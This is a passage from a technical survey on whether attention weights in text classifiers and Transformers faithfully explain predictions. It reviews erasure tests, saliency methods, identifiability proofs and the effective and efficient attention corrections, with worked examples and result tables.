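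Depth alone may make predictions depend less on the attention weights. In a preliminary experiment, Tutek and Šnajder stacked up to three recurrent layers under the attention layer, and shuffling the weights hurt performance less with each added layer. On IMDB, shuffling lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from these figures, and their model was not a Transformer. But the trend is consistent with each added layer spreading information more widely across positions before the attention layer, and every Transformer layer also mixes information across positions.

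## Whether the most attended inputs matter most

Jain and Wallace changed all the attention weights of a text at once. Most people looking at a heatmap just want to know whether the prediction depended on the brightest words, and removing those words tests this directly. Serrano and Smith (2019) built such a test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently of Jain and Wallace and at about the same time. Other researchers later ran versions of it on Transformers.

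### The erasure test, step by step

Serrano and Smith treat attention weights as a ranking in which an item with a higher weight should matter more to the output, and they test whether this ranking is correct.

1. Run the classifier on a text and record the predicted class and the attention weights.
2. Sort the items (words or sentences) by weight, highest first.
3. Set the highest remaining weight to zero and divide the other weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
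4. Feed the new weighted sum to the output layer. If the predicted class has changed, stop and record the share of items removed. If not, return to step 3.

With $R$ as the set of items removed so far, each remaining item gets the weight

$$\alpha'_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} \alpha_j}$$

If the item with the largest weight is removed from weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the others are rescaled to sum to 1, giving 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, and the prediction might change for that reason alone. If the predicted class stays the same until no items are left, a vector of zeros replaces the sum. Serrano and Smith excluded the few kinds of text for which the test has no meaning, such as those with only one item or those whose predicted class stayed the same even with the vector of zeros.

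The test removes attention weights but leaves the hidden states unchanged, so it checks only whether attention correctly ranks its own inputs by importance. Serrano and Smith call this the lowest standard one might expect attention to meet. A heatmap of weights that meet this standard could still mislead readers about which words matter.

Ideally, one would compare the number of removals with the size of the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision. But a review of 16 sentences has 65,536 subsets, and a review of several hundred words has far too many to try. Serrano and Smith instead ran the same test with three other rankings: a random one, one based on the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. None of these is sure to find the smallest set, but if one of them changes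 the decision after fewer removals, the attention ranking was not the best available.

### The most attended sentence against a random one

The four datasets were Yahoo Answers, which has questions on ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The models had to rate the Amazon and Yelp reviews on a five-point scale and the IMDB reviews on a ten-point scale, which is harder than the positive-or-negative IMDB task in the earlier experiments. Half of the classifiers were hierarchical. They attended to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and the test covered only their attention to sentences. The other half were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. Below the attention layer, each model had a recurrent network, a convolutional network that mixed each word with at most two neighbours on either side, or nothing. None of the 24 resulting models was a Transformer.

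Removing the most attended item nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar weights. But even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

The predicted class changed much less often than the probabilities. The table gives the results from *Is Attention Interpretable?* for the hierarchical classifiers with recurrent networks, as percentages of test texts.

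| Dataset | Only removing the top sentence changes the class | Only removing a random sentence does | Either removal does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Removing only the most attended sentence changed the model's prediction three to nine times as often as removing a random one, so the weights carry some information. But in Amazon reviews, which average about four sentences, removing the most attended sentence left the predicted rating unchanged in nearly 90 per cent of cases.

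This low figure is weak evidence against attention. If a question mentions basketball in three sentences and any one of them is enough to classify it as sports, removing one sentence can't change the predicted topic, so even a perfect ranking would fail. Serrano and Smith give a similar explanation, though they still find the result surprising for such short lists of sentences. Redundancy is a general problem for erasure tests that remove one item at a time.

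### Removing several items

Removing items one after another avoids this problem, and here attention did worse. Removing items in order of attention usually changed the decision with fewer removals than a random order, but often took many more than the gradient ranking. In ten of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional network, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

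The rankings differed on some highly attended items, not only on the many words with tiny weights. Removing items in gradient or product order often changed the decision after about 0.25 less of the total attention weight was gone than removing them in attention order, so some highly attended items must have still been in place.

Flat recurrent classifiers often kept their decision until a large share of the words were removed. The softmax typically gives high weights to only a few words, so removing the words highlighted in the heatmap was often not enough to change the decision, and many low-weight words had to be removed too. The decision changed much sooner in convolutional models, and sooner still in models that did not mix information between words. In the models without mixing, attention ranked items by importance about as well as the gradient did, or better. These differences fit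 the earlier finding that recurrent networks spread the evidence over many hidden states.

In the appendix, removing the single item ranked highest by attention changed the decision more often than removing the one ranked highest by gradient in 14 of the 24 models. The gradient's advantage came from texts where several items had to be removed to change the decision. Ranking by the product of attention weight and gradient worked better than ranking by attention alone in all 24 models, even when only one item was removed.

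### Why the gradient helps

These results make sense once one writes out what the output layer does. As explained earlier, the score of such a classifier is a weighted average of the scores $p_i$ that the text would get if all the weight were on position $i$. Leaving out the constant in the output layer, the score, its gradient and the product are

$$s = \sum_i \alpha_i p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i} = p_i, \qquad \alpha_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i} = \alpha_i p_i$$

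The product is exactly what position $i$ adds to the score. The attention weight, one of its two factors, is never negative and does not depend on what the output layer does with the hidden state.

Suppose a review has two words, "slow" and "superb", and a classifier calls a text positive if its score is above zero. For simplicity, each hidden state represents only its own word.

| | "slow" | "superb" |
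|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gradient (score with all weight on the word) | −1 | 4 |
| Weight times gradient | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Score of the review after erasing the word | 4 | −1 |

The score is $-0.6 + 1.6 = 1$, so the classifier labels the review positive, with a probability of about 0.73. The heatmap highlights "slow", the word with the most attention, but erasing it raises the probability of "positive" to 0.98. Erasing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.27 and changes the decision. A reader who took the heatmap as a list of reasons would therefore think that "slow" supported the prediction, when it actually counted against it.

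The gradient alone has the opposite weakness, since a word with a weight of 0.001 can have a very high $p_i$ and rank first by gradient, although removing it does almost nothing. This is probably why the top item by gradient so often mattered less than the top item by attention.

The rescaling in the erasure test has a side effect that the same algebra brings out. Removing item $i$ changes the score by

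$$s_{-i} - s = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(s - p_i)$$

If $p_i$ equals the overall score, removing the item changes nothing, however high its weight. If $p_i$ is positive but below the overall score, the item contributes positively, yet removing it raises the score because its weight moves to stronger items. Whether such an item supports the prediction therefore depends on what replaces it. Erasure tests always involve a choice of this kind, and their results partly depend on it.

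Counting changed decisions also works only when there are few classes. Serrano and Smith note that in translation or language modelling, where a model chooses among thousands of words, almost any disturbance might change the output. They add that their definition of importance is strict. One could instead ask whether attention finds the items that contribute most towards any class, and under that definition some of the highlighting of "slow" would be justified.

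### Whether the highlighted input supports the prediction

How often the most attended input counts against the prediction is something one can measure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, take the input $x^*$ with the largest score, remove it, and record how far the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$ falls:

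$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

Removing an input with a positive score should lower the predicted probability, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. The opposite result counts as a violation. Since attention weights are never negative, it is a violation whenever removing the most attended input makes the model more confident, as with "slow".

The results are averages over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask. Each method can give the model something unlike its training data, and averaging makes the results depend less on any one method.

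The text experiments used recurrent and convolutional networks with one attention layer. The Transformers were VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images, so their inputs include image regions. The Transformer figures for raw attention and for attention times gradient use the last attention layer. The table gives the average share of violations and, for the Transformers, the rank correlation between the size of each score and the measured effect of removing inputs.

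| Score | Violations, models without Transformer layers | Violations, Transformers | Rank correlation, Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 47% | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 31% | 45% | 0.36 |
| Attention times gradient | 7% | 29% | 0.13 |
| Input times gradient | 12% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 10% | 42% | 0.32 |

Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. On the Transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores at picking an input that supported the answer. The correlation of 0.36 shows that attention carried some information about how much inputs mattered, but it carried almost none about whether they supported the answer or counted against it.

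Multiplying attention weights by the gradient helped far less on the Transformers than on the simpler models, and the correlation got worse. In a classifier with one attention layer, the product is what a position contributes to the score, but in the last layer of a Transformer it is only a local estimate of that contribution and leaves out what the earlier layers did. The best method in the comparison combines attention and gradients from all the layers, and it had 21 per cent violations and a correlation of 0.43.

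Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the sign of the gradient, but their own figures do not fully support this. On Yelp, raw attention had 31 per cent violations, and multiplying it by the full gradient reduced them to 2 per cent. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16 per cent, and using only its size gave 15. On AG News, size alone did much better than sign alone, with 7 per cent against 18. A score without a sign can still do well if it ranks a more influential input first.

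People take a highlighted region of a picture as the reason for a model's answer, but on these two Transformers, confidence in the answer often rose without that region. A defender of attention could object that such a violation is only a misreading, because a weight was never meant to have a sign. That is true of the weight itself, but people still read it as support for the answer. It is unclear how far these results carry over to models that process only text.

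### BERT with an attention layer on top

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, extended the erasure test to BERT. They put the same kind of attention layer on top of BERT and four other networks, and trained each combination on five tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hospital records. They then deleted words from the input and reran the whole model. This is a harder test for attention than Serrano and Smith's, because the weights have to identify the right words, not just the right hidden states.

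| Network under the attention layer | Removing the most attended word changes the class | Average share of words to remove, by attention | Average share, by attention times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, without mixing | 8.0% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Convolutional | 9.3% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 6.2% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| BERT | 4.8% | 0.59 | 0.52 |

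BERT came last on every measure, and the gradient helped it least. Chrysostomou and Aletras think this is because BERT mixes information between words more thoroughly than the other networks do. The experiment left BERT's own attention heads alone, so none of these figures concerns them.

As a remedy, they gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score $s_{x_i}$ that does not depend on context, and multiplied it into the weighted sum:

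$$c = \sum_i h_i\, \alpha_i\, s_{x_i}$$

With the simplest version of this, the share of words that had to be removed from BERT's input fell from 0.59 to 0.46 for raw attention and from 0.52 to 0.29 for attention times gradient. F1 dropped by about two points on the SST sentiment sentences.

In the four other networks, the most attended word changed the decision less often than before, so the change did not make the heatmap more reliable in every network. Presumably, some of the information in the attention weight had moved into the word's score, which the gradient takes into account but a heatmap of the weights does not show.

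### Heatmaps that people find convincing

Erasure tests don't measure how people judge attention maps, which they tend to like. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) measured both how convincing the maps were and how well they matched the model's behaviour. The model was a recurrent classifier with attention that predicts how one party in a sentence feels about, or affects, another. Zhong and colleagues trained one version to attend to the words that human annotators had marked as expressing this relation, which also made its predictions more accurate.

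Crowd workers judged the attention maps of both versions on news sentences from one dataset, MPQA, that both versions had classified correctly. The workers called the trained attention sensible in 93.3 per cent of cases and the ordinary attention sensible in 87.9 per cent. When asked to choose, they preferred the trained version 34.7 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 18.0 per cent, and the rest were draws.

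To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word with a placeholder and noted which replacement lowered the model's confidence most. They then went down the attention ranking until they reached that word. With the trained attention on MPQA, this took 17 words on average, and the words ranked above it held 0.69 of the total attention weight. A random ranking would give about 0.5. The heatmaps were therefore worse than chance at locating the word that the prediction depended on most, even though people called them sensible more than nine times out of ten.

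On a second dataset, GFBF, the same training made attention both convincing and faithful. In one example, the task is to say how socialized medicine affects Medicare, given the sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive". Ordinary attention went to "Medicare", while the trained attention went to "hurt". For correctly classified sentences, the number of words one had to check to find the most influential one fell from 8.5 to 2.0, and training on just 100 human annotations worked nearly as well. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the results differ between the datasets because of the annotations, which are usually one or two words long in GFBF but over four words long in MPQA, where they include words the model does not need.

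High ratings alone therefore don't distinguish the two cases. This matters for systems that show users attention weights to justify a prediction. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) predict which laws apply to a legal case, and for each law they present the sentences with the highest attention weights as those most responsible for the prediction. They compare this with asking a language model, GPT-4o mini or Mistral 7B, to explain in words why a law applies, and they test the explanations both automatically and with human judges.

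Their attention model avoids one of the problems above because a Transformer turns each sentence of the case into a vector separately, so no vector contains information from another sentence when the model applies the weights. The other problem remains because a sentence can get a high weight for a given law by showing that the law does not apply. A lawyer who sees only the weight cannot tell whether the sentence counts for or against applying the law.

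### The case for saliency methods

The large improvement from multiplying by the gradient raises the question of whether the attention weight is still needed. Saliency methods, also called post-hoc methods, do not use attention weights. They work out how the finished prediction depends on each input word, using gradients or the effects of deleting words.

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau agree with Bastings and Filippova (2020), who argued that attention weights can mislead as explanations. The reasoning is hard to dispute within its limits. The whole computation from input to output determines which words a prediction depends on, and an attention weight is one intermediate quantity in that computation.

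Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau show the difference on a model simple enough for exact formulas. It has one attention layer with several heads, and a linear output that uses only the result at one special token. There is no residual connection, normalisation or feed-forward block. For a single head, the score is $f = \sum_t \alpha_t p_t$ with $p_t = u^\top v_t$, where $v_t$ is the value vector at position $t$ and $u$ holds the output weights. Calculus then gives the gradient with respect to the word's vector $e_t$:

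$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t \left[\, W_v^\top u + (p_t - f)\, \frac{W_k^\top q}{\sqrt{d_h}} \,\right]$$

Here $q$ is the query of the special token, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the value and key matrices. A small change to a word alters what its position passes on, which is the part with $W_v$, and also how much weight the position draws away from the others, which is the part with $W_k$. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies both, so a word with almost no weight has almost no gradient. But two words with equal weights can have very different gradients, depending on how $p_t$ compares with the overall score. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector gives

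$$e_t^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t p_t + \alpha_t (p_t - f)\, \frac{q^\top k_t}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

which contains the position's actual contribution $\alpha_t p_t$, sign included, plus a correction for the shift in weights.

They illustrate this with a review in which every method they tried highlights the word "questionable". Only gradient times input and LIME mark it as counting against a positive verdict. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results. The average and the maximum of the heads' attention weights both rank "popular" highest, and no other method does. They conclude that saliency methods give more useful information than attention weights alone. This is well founded for their model, but a full Transformer has additional parts that the formulas don't cover.

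### Disagreement among saliency methods

The usual reply is that saliency methods also disagree with each other. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* reports that in 2021 Neely et al. compared several methods on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They concluded that agreement between methods should not count as evidence of quality unless the right answer is known. In 2022 they found little correlation among the methods, especially in complex settings, and questioned whether an ideal explanation exists. These findings weaken the tests that judged attention by its correlation with gradients.

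Erasure offers a partial way out, because it compares every method with what the model does. It does not always favour saliency methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras also ran such methods on their models, and averaging their BERT results over the five tasks and two kinds of attention layer gives the following shares of words that had to go before the decision changed:

| Ranking, BERT with an added attention layer | Share of words to remove |
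|---|---|
| Leaving out each word in turn | 0.44 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 |
| Raw attention | 0.59 |
| Input times gradient | 0.73 |

Raw attention did better than one of the standard saliency methods and only slightly worse than another. The most successful ranking comes from leaving out each word in turn and measuring the effect. This is almost the same operation as the test used to compare the rankings, so its lead is weak evidence that it would also win by another standard. On the recurrent models, both gradient methods clearly beat raw attention. Replacing attention with a saliency method is therefore good advice for some models and some methods, but for a Transformer one has to check whether the chosen method does better.

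Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, raise a more basic difficulty. Many attribution methods give each word one number, and a natural way to read the numbers is that removing a word lowers the output by its number. This treats the model, at least near the text in question, as a sum:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

They prove that a Transformer with one layer cannot compute such a sum, apart from trivial cases. The proof relies on texts that repeat one word, such as "good", "good good" and "good good good". Every position in these texts has the same value vector, because in the first layer that vector depends only on the word. Since the attention weights sum to one, the head returns the same average for each text. The model's output therefore stays the same, whereas a sum would grow by $w(\text{good})$ with each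 repetition.

The proof leaves out the vectors that encode a word's position, although Leemann and colleagues say their experiments on practical models, which have these vectors, support the same conclusion. The proof also concerns exact equality over all texts up to a given length. An attribution method only has to describe how the model behaves around one text, and the theorem does not give the size of the error there. Leemann and colleagues come close to calling such methods unfit for Transformers, a claim that needs the experiments as well as the proof.

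The two-word review shows the problem. The classifier gives "slow" alone a score of −1, "superb" alone a score of 4, and the two together a score of 1. The only sum that fits all three has $b = 2$, $w(\text{slow}) = -3$ and $w(\text{superb}) = 2$. That sum gives "superb superb" a score of 6, but the classifier gives it 4, because attention averages instead of adding.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each word two numbers instead: a value, which is the effect the word has by itself, and an importance, which determines how much it counts when other words are present. They report that this method predicts the behaviour of Transformers considerably better than competing methods, or about as well with a fraction of the computation. In the two-word review, the values are −1 and 4, and the importances produce the weights 0.6 and 0.4. An attention heatmap of that classifier would show the importances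 but not the values. In a Transformer with many heads and layers, no single map of weights would show the importances either.

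## Why one head output can come from many sets of weights

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights, and the ones they found kept the prediction only approximately the same. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that, for each Transformer head taken separately, other weights exist that give exactly the same output once the text is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if no other weights could have produced the head's output.

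### Three tokens

If three tokens have transformed value vectors that are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give a head output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) also give 2. The second token supplies none of the output with (0.5, 0, 0.5) and all of it with (0, 1, 0).

These sets of weights differ by multiples of (1, −2, 1). Adding $\lambda$ times this row changes the output by $\lambda(1 - 4 + 3) = 0$ and the sum of the weights by $\lambda(1 - 2 + 1) = 0$. Starting from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), $\lambda$ can range from −0.2 to 0.3 without making any weight negative, and the two endpoints give the other two sets. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so a real head can only get close to the endpoints, but every set of weights between them is a valid alternative.

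The output sometimes determines the weights. An output of 1 is possible only if the first token has all the weight, and an output of 1.01 allows only a narrow range of weights.

### Longer texts and longer vectors

For a text of $n$ tokens, put the transformed value vectors $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ under each other as the rows of a matrix $T$. If $\alpha$ is the row of weights for one position, the head's output there is

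$$o = \alpha T$$

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be built by scaling and adding the others. Each row of $T$ comes from a value vector of $d_h$ numbers, which the output matrix maps to a longer vector. This mapping cannot increase the rank, so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_h$, however long the text is.

A change $\delta$ to the weights leaves the output exactly as it was if $\delta T = 0$. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the number of independent changes of this kind is $n$ minus the rank of $T$, which is at least $n - d_h$. The new weights must also sum to one, so the numbers in $\delta$ must sum to zero. This removes at most one more direction:

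$$\text{independent directions of change} \;\ge\; n - d_h - 1$$

For the three tokens, this gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, the direction (1, −2, 1).

The weights also have to stay non-negative, but this limits only how far one can go in each direction. All the weights from a softmax are positive, so a small enough step in any direction keeps them positive. The largest possible step is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\, \delta_j < 0} \frac{\alpha_j}{|\delta_j|}$$

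The count therefore gives the number of directions in which the weights can change, but not how large those changes can be. If some weights are close to zero, the changes possible in many directions may be tiny.

BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers per head, and it accepts texts of up to 512 tokens. If $T$ has the full rank of 64, the freedom for each row of weights is as follows:

| Tokens in the text | Free numbers in a row of weights | Directions that leave the output unchanged |
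|---|---|---|
| 65 | 64 | 0 |
| 128 | 127 | 63 |
| 512 | 511 | 447 |

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, checked the rank in a one-layer Transformer they had trained on IMDB reviews. The rank rose with text length up to 64 tokens and then stayed at 64, as the theory predicts.

Since the head's output is exactly the same, everything the model computes from it is the same too, including the final prediction. Adding more layers cannot recover which set of weights produced the output.

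In the recurrent classifiers from the earlier experiments, the attention weights can vary even more without changing the prediction, because with two classes each hidden state affects the prediction only through its score $p_t$. For a review of 179 tokens, this leaves at least 177 independent directions in which the weights can change.

### Removing the part that cannot affect the output

Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction that they call effective attention. It splits a row of weights into two parts at right angles to each other. One part lies entirely in the directions with $\delta T = 0$, and the correction discards it. What remains is the row with the smallest sum of squares among all rows that give the same output:

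$$\alpha^{\mathrm{eff}} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_j a_j^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad aT = \alpha T$$

To compute effective attention, Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, apply the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to the value vectors. This gives them the directions to subtract from the raw weights. They have to repeat the decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads, so the method is slower than reading off the raw weights.

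In the three-token example, effective attention turns all three sets of weights into (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which gives the output 2 but adds up to 0.86. The result is no longer a probability distribution because the split removes any change with $\delta T = 0$, whether or not that change sums to zero. Effective weights can also be negative. If the values were −1, 2 and 3, the first token would get a negative effective weight whenever the output was positive.

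In this example, the effective weights are proportional to the values 1, 2 and 3, whatever the original weights were. In general, effective attention depends only on $T$ and the head's output, so we cannot use it to identify which of the possible sets of weights the head used. Brunner and colleagues considered requiring the effective weights to sum to one, but were unsure how to interpret the result. They also suggested that negative signs might carry useful information.

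Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens the two were identical, and for longer texts the correlation between them fell. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked at the separator token, which BERT places after each part of its input, but effective attention did not. In one passage, the highest effective weight away from the diagonal linked the verb "make" with a "them" 48 positions away, which the raw weights had obscured. Effective attention in that passage also dropped to almost nothing on the special token at the start of the text. They warned against generalising from one passage.

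Sun and Marasović tested this on BERT with five language tasks. On most of them, effective attention gave less weight to the separator and punctuation and more to nouns, verbs and pronouns, but it still gave weight to the token at the start. They also sorted the attention maps by pattern. One pattern is a vertical stripe, which means that many positions attend to the same token, usually a separator. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the share of maps with vertical stripes fell from 47 to 17 per cent.

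This drop is larger than the theory predicts. According to Brunner and colleagues, the texts in MRPC's development set have 58 tokens on average and never more than 92, so many of them are too short to have anything to remove. Sun and Marasović state the condition for the maximum input length, which they set to 128. They may therefore have counted the padding added to short texts, in which case part of the drop would come from the padding.

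### Weights that the queries and keys can produce

The proof assumes the weights can be chosen freely, but a head computes them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj and colleagues object that an alternative should count only if some queries and keys could produce it. The head's table of scores is the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so its rank is at most the key length $d_k$, which is also 64 in the original Transformer. Many tables of weights would need scores of a higher rank.

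Whether a head can produce the same output with different weights depends on its keys. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with values 1, 2 and 3, and its queries and keys are also single numbers. If the keys are 0, 1 and 2, a query $q$ gives weights proportional to $1$, $r$ and $r^2$, where $r = e^q$. The output is then 2 only if $r = 1$, which makes the weights equal. If the keys are 0, 1 and 0 instead, the weights are proportional to $1$, $r$ and $1$. They still vary with the query, but the output is always 2.

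Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the objection on IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 random alternative sets of weights that met all the conditions in the proof by Brunner and colleagues, then calculated the scores needed to produce them. The rank of the score matrix was always too high for the head to have produced any of these alternatives.

This does not rule out reachable alternatives. Random tables almost always have the highest possible rank, so a random search would miss the reachable alternatives even if there were many. Comparing the number of free values with the number of conditions suggests that there are many. For 128 tokens and keys of length 64, the reachable tables of weights have 12,224 free values, while keeping the outputs at all positions fixed imposes 8,192 conditions. With keys of length 32, there are only 7,136 free values, fewer than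 the conditions. These counts allow every token's query and key to change. If the keys stay fixed and only one position's query changes, there are 64 free values for 64 conditions, which usually leaves no continuous range of alternatives.

The count supports the more cautious conclusion of Bhardwaj and colleagues that ordinary attention weights can still be non-unique. They recommend shorter keys to make alternative weights rarer. They also propose lengthening each head's value vectors from 64 to 512 numbers and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. In their trained classifier, this made the weights unique for IMDB reviews of up to about 380 tokens.

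Neither change made the one-layer classifiers less accurate. With keys of length 64, the ordinary version classified 80.3 per cent of IMDB reviews correctly, and the version with longer value vectors 87.7 per cent. With keys of length 1, both exceeded 88 per cent. Oddly, longer keys reduced accuracy, which may mean that the task needs only very simple attention. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much such changes would harm a large language model's performance.

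### Efficient attention and the defence of attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, think non-uniqueness is a real threat to attention as an explanation, but that they can remove it. They require a faithful explanation to support a statement of the form "if this had been different, the prediction would have been different". Attention weights don't support such a statement if other weights give the same prediction. They accept that alternative weights can be harmless when a text contains several clues that are each sufficient for the prediction.

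Another argument is that attention must have explanatory value because a Transformer without it would be no better than its feed-forward blocks alone. Like the drops in accuracy on SNLI, this shows that the model needs attention, but it doesn't show that the weights explain a particular answer.

Their fix, which they call efficient attention, adds the requirement that Brunner and colleagues had considered. Among the weights that give the same output and sum to one, it picks those with the smallest sum of squares. All three sets in the example become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which looks like a sensible distribution.

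Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, but this is wrong. If tokens with values 1, 2 and 3 have weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), the output is 2.85 and efficient attention is about (−0.09, 0.33, 0.76). Their proof works for two tokens, but the step from $n$ to $n+1$ tokens fails because it applies the result for $n$ tokens to the first $n$ weights, which no longer sum to one. Efficient weights sum to one but can be negative, so they are not always a probability distribution either.

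In the first of three experiments on Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers, which are not Transformers, Naim and Asher replaced the attention weights with the efficient version of those weights. This changed the predictions by a root-mean-square difference of 0.02 to 0.03 on four datasets. Algebraically, the difference should be zero, and they attribute the discrepancy to calculation error.

The second experiment compared the normal model with Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary. Naim and Asher expected the efficient weights to agree where the predictions did, and they call the remaining differences negligible. Another of their measures, which they consider less robust, conflicts with this. On a scale from 0 (identical weights) to 1, it gives 0.15 on AG News, 0.29 on SST, 0.33 on IMDB and 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups. There was little reason to expect agreement, because their theorem compares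 weights that apply to the same hidden states and give the same weighted sum, whereas the adversary is a separately trained model that only has to match the final prediction.

In the third experiment, Naim and Asher replaced each weight $\alpha_j$ with $1 - \alpha_j$, took the efficient version of the new weights, and found that the predictions changed. They meant this to show that different efficient weights lead to different predictions. But for a text of $n$ tokens, the new weights sum to $n - 1$ instead of one, and they do not mention rescaling them. The predictions may have changed only because the weighted sum became much larger.

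Efficient attention also has a drawback as a heatmap, because it flattens the weights and a nearly uniform map gives a reader very little information. The flattening occurs because, among weights that sum to one, those with the smallest sum of squares are the closest to uniform. Naim and Asher observe this effect and use it to explain why uniform weights often work well in classifiers.

### The weights that the model computed

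Different sets of attention weights can produce the same head output, just as 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 both make 4. A single output therefore isn't enough to work out which weights produced it. But the head still computes one particular set of weights, which anyone with access to the model can read off, and that record isn't false just because other weights could have produced the same output.

The particular weights also matter as soon as an input changes. Suppose that the second token's value rises from 2 to 5 while the weights stay the same:

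| Weights on the three tokens | Output with values 1, 2, 3 | Output with values 1, 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 2 | 3.8 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 5 |
| Effective attention (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) | 2 | 2.9 |
| Efficient attention (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 2 | 3 |

If the head used the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), its new output is 3.8, and both corrected versions give the wrong value. The corrections remove a part of the weights that doesn't affect the current output but does affect how the output responds when a token changes. People who ask whether a word mattered are usually asking what would happen if it changed, so the raw weights can be the better guide within a single head.

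Observing the head on many inputs can therefore reveal what one output hides. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved this for a single head whose output is one number. An input with a single token gives that token's value, because its weight must be one. For an input with two tokens whose values are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output $y$ then determines the weight on the first:

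$$y = w v_1 + (1 - w) v_2 \quad \Rightarrow \quad w = \frac{y - v_2}{v_1 - v_2}$$

The weight gives the difference between the two scores, which is one linear equation in the entries of the matrix that produces the scores. For input vectors of $d$ numbers, about $d^2$ suitable inputs are enough to find the whole matrix. The matrix can then be used to calculate the weights for any text, including a long one whose output alone would leave the weights free to vary in hundreds of directions.

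*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to stacks of multi-head attention layers without feed-forward blocks or normalisation. If the output of every layer is visible, a limited number of short inputs almost always determines what each layer computes for inputs of any length. With the dimensions of the original Transformer, these inputs need at most 65 tokens, which is also the maximum input length at which a head's output can determine its attention weights.

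With several heads, some ambiguity remains even if one can test every possible input. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that the final output alone is enough to distinguish heads with different scoring rules, provided that the outputs are exact. But if two heads always compute the same weights, the output depends only on the sum of their contributions. For example, if one head adds 5 for a token and the other subtracts 4, no test of the output can distinguish the pair from a single head that adds 1.

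## How value vectors and multiple heads change what attention passes on

How much each position adds to the attention output depends on the attention weights, the lengths of the transformed value vectors, and whether the heads reinforce or cancel each other. In real Transformers, the last two factors can change which tokens look important, so the weights alone do not show how much each position contributes.

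### Weight times vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring what position $j$ contributes to a head's output at position $i$ by the length of its weighted vector, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\, \|f(x_j)\|$$

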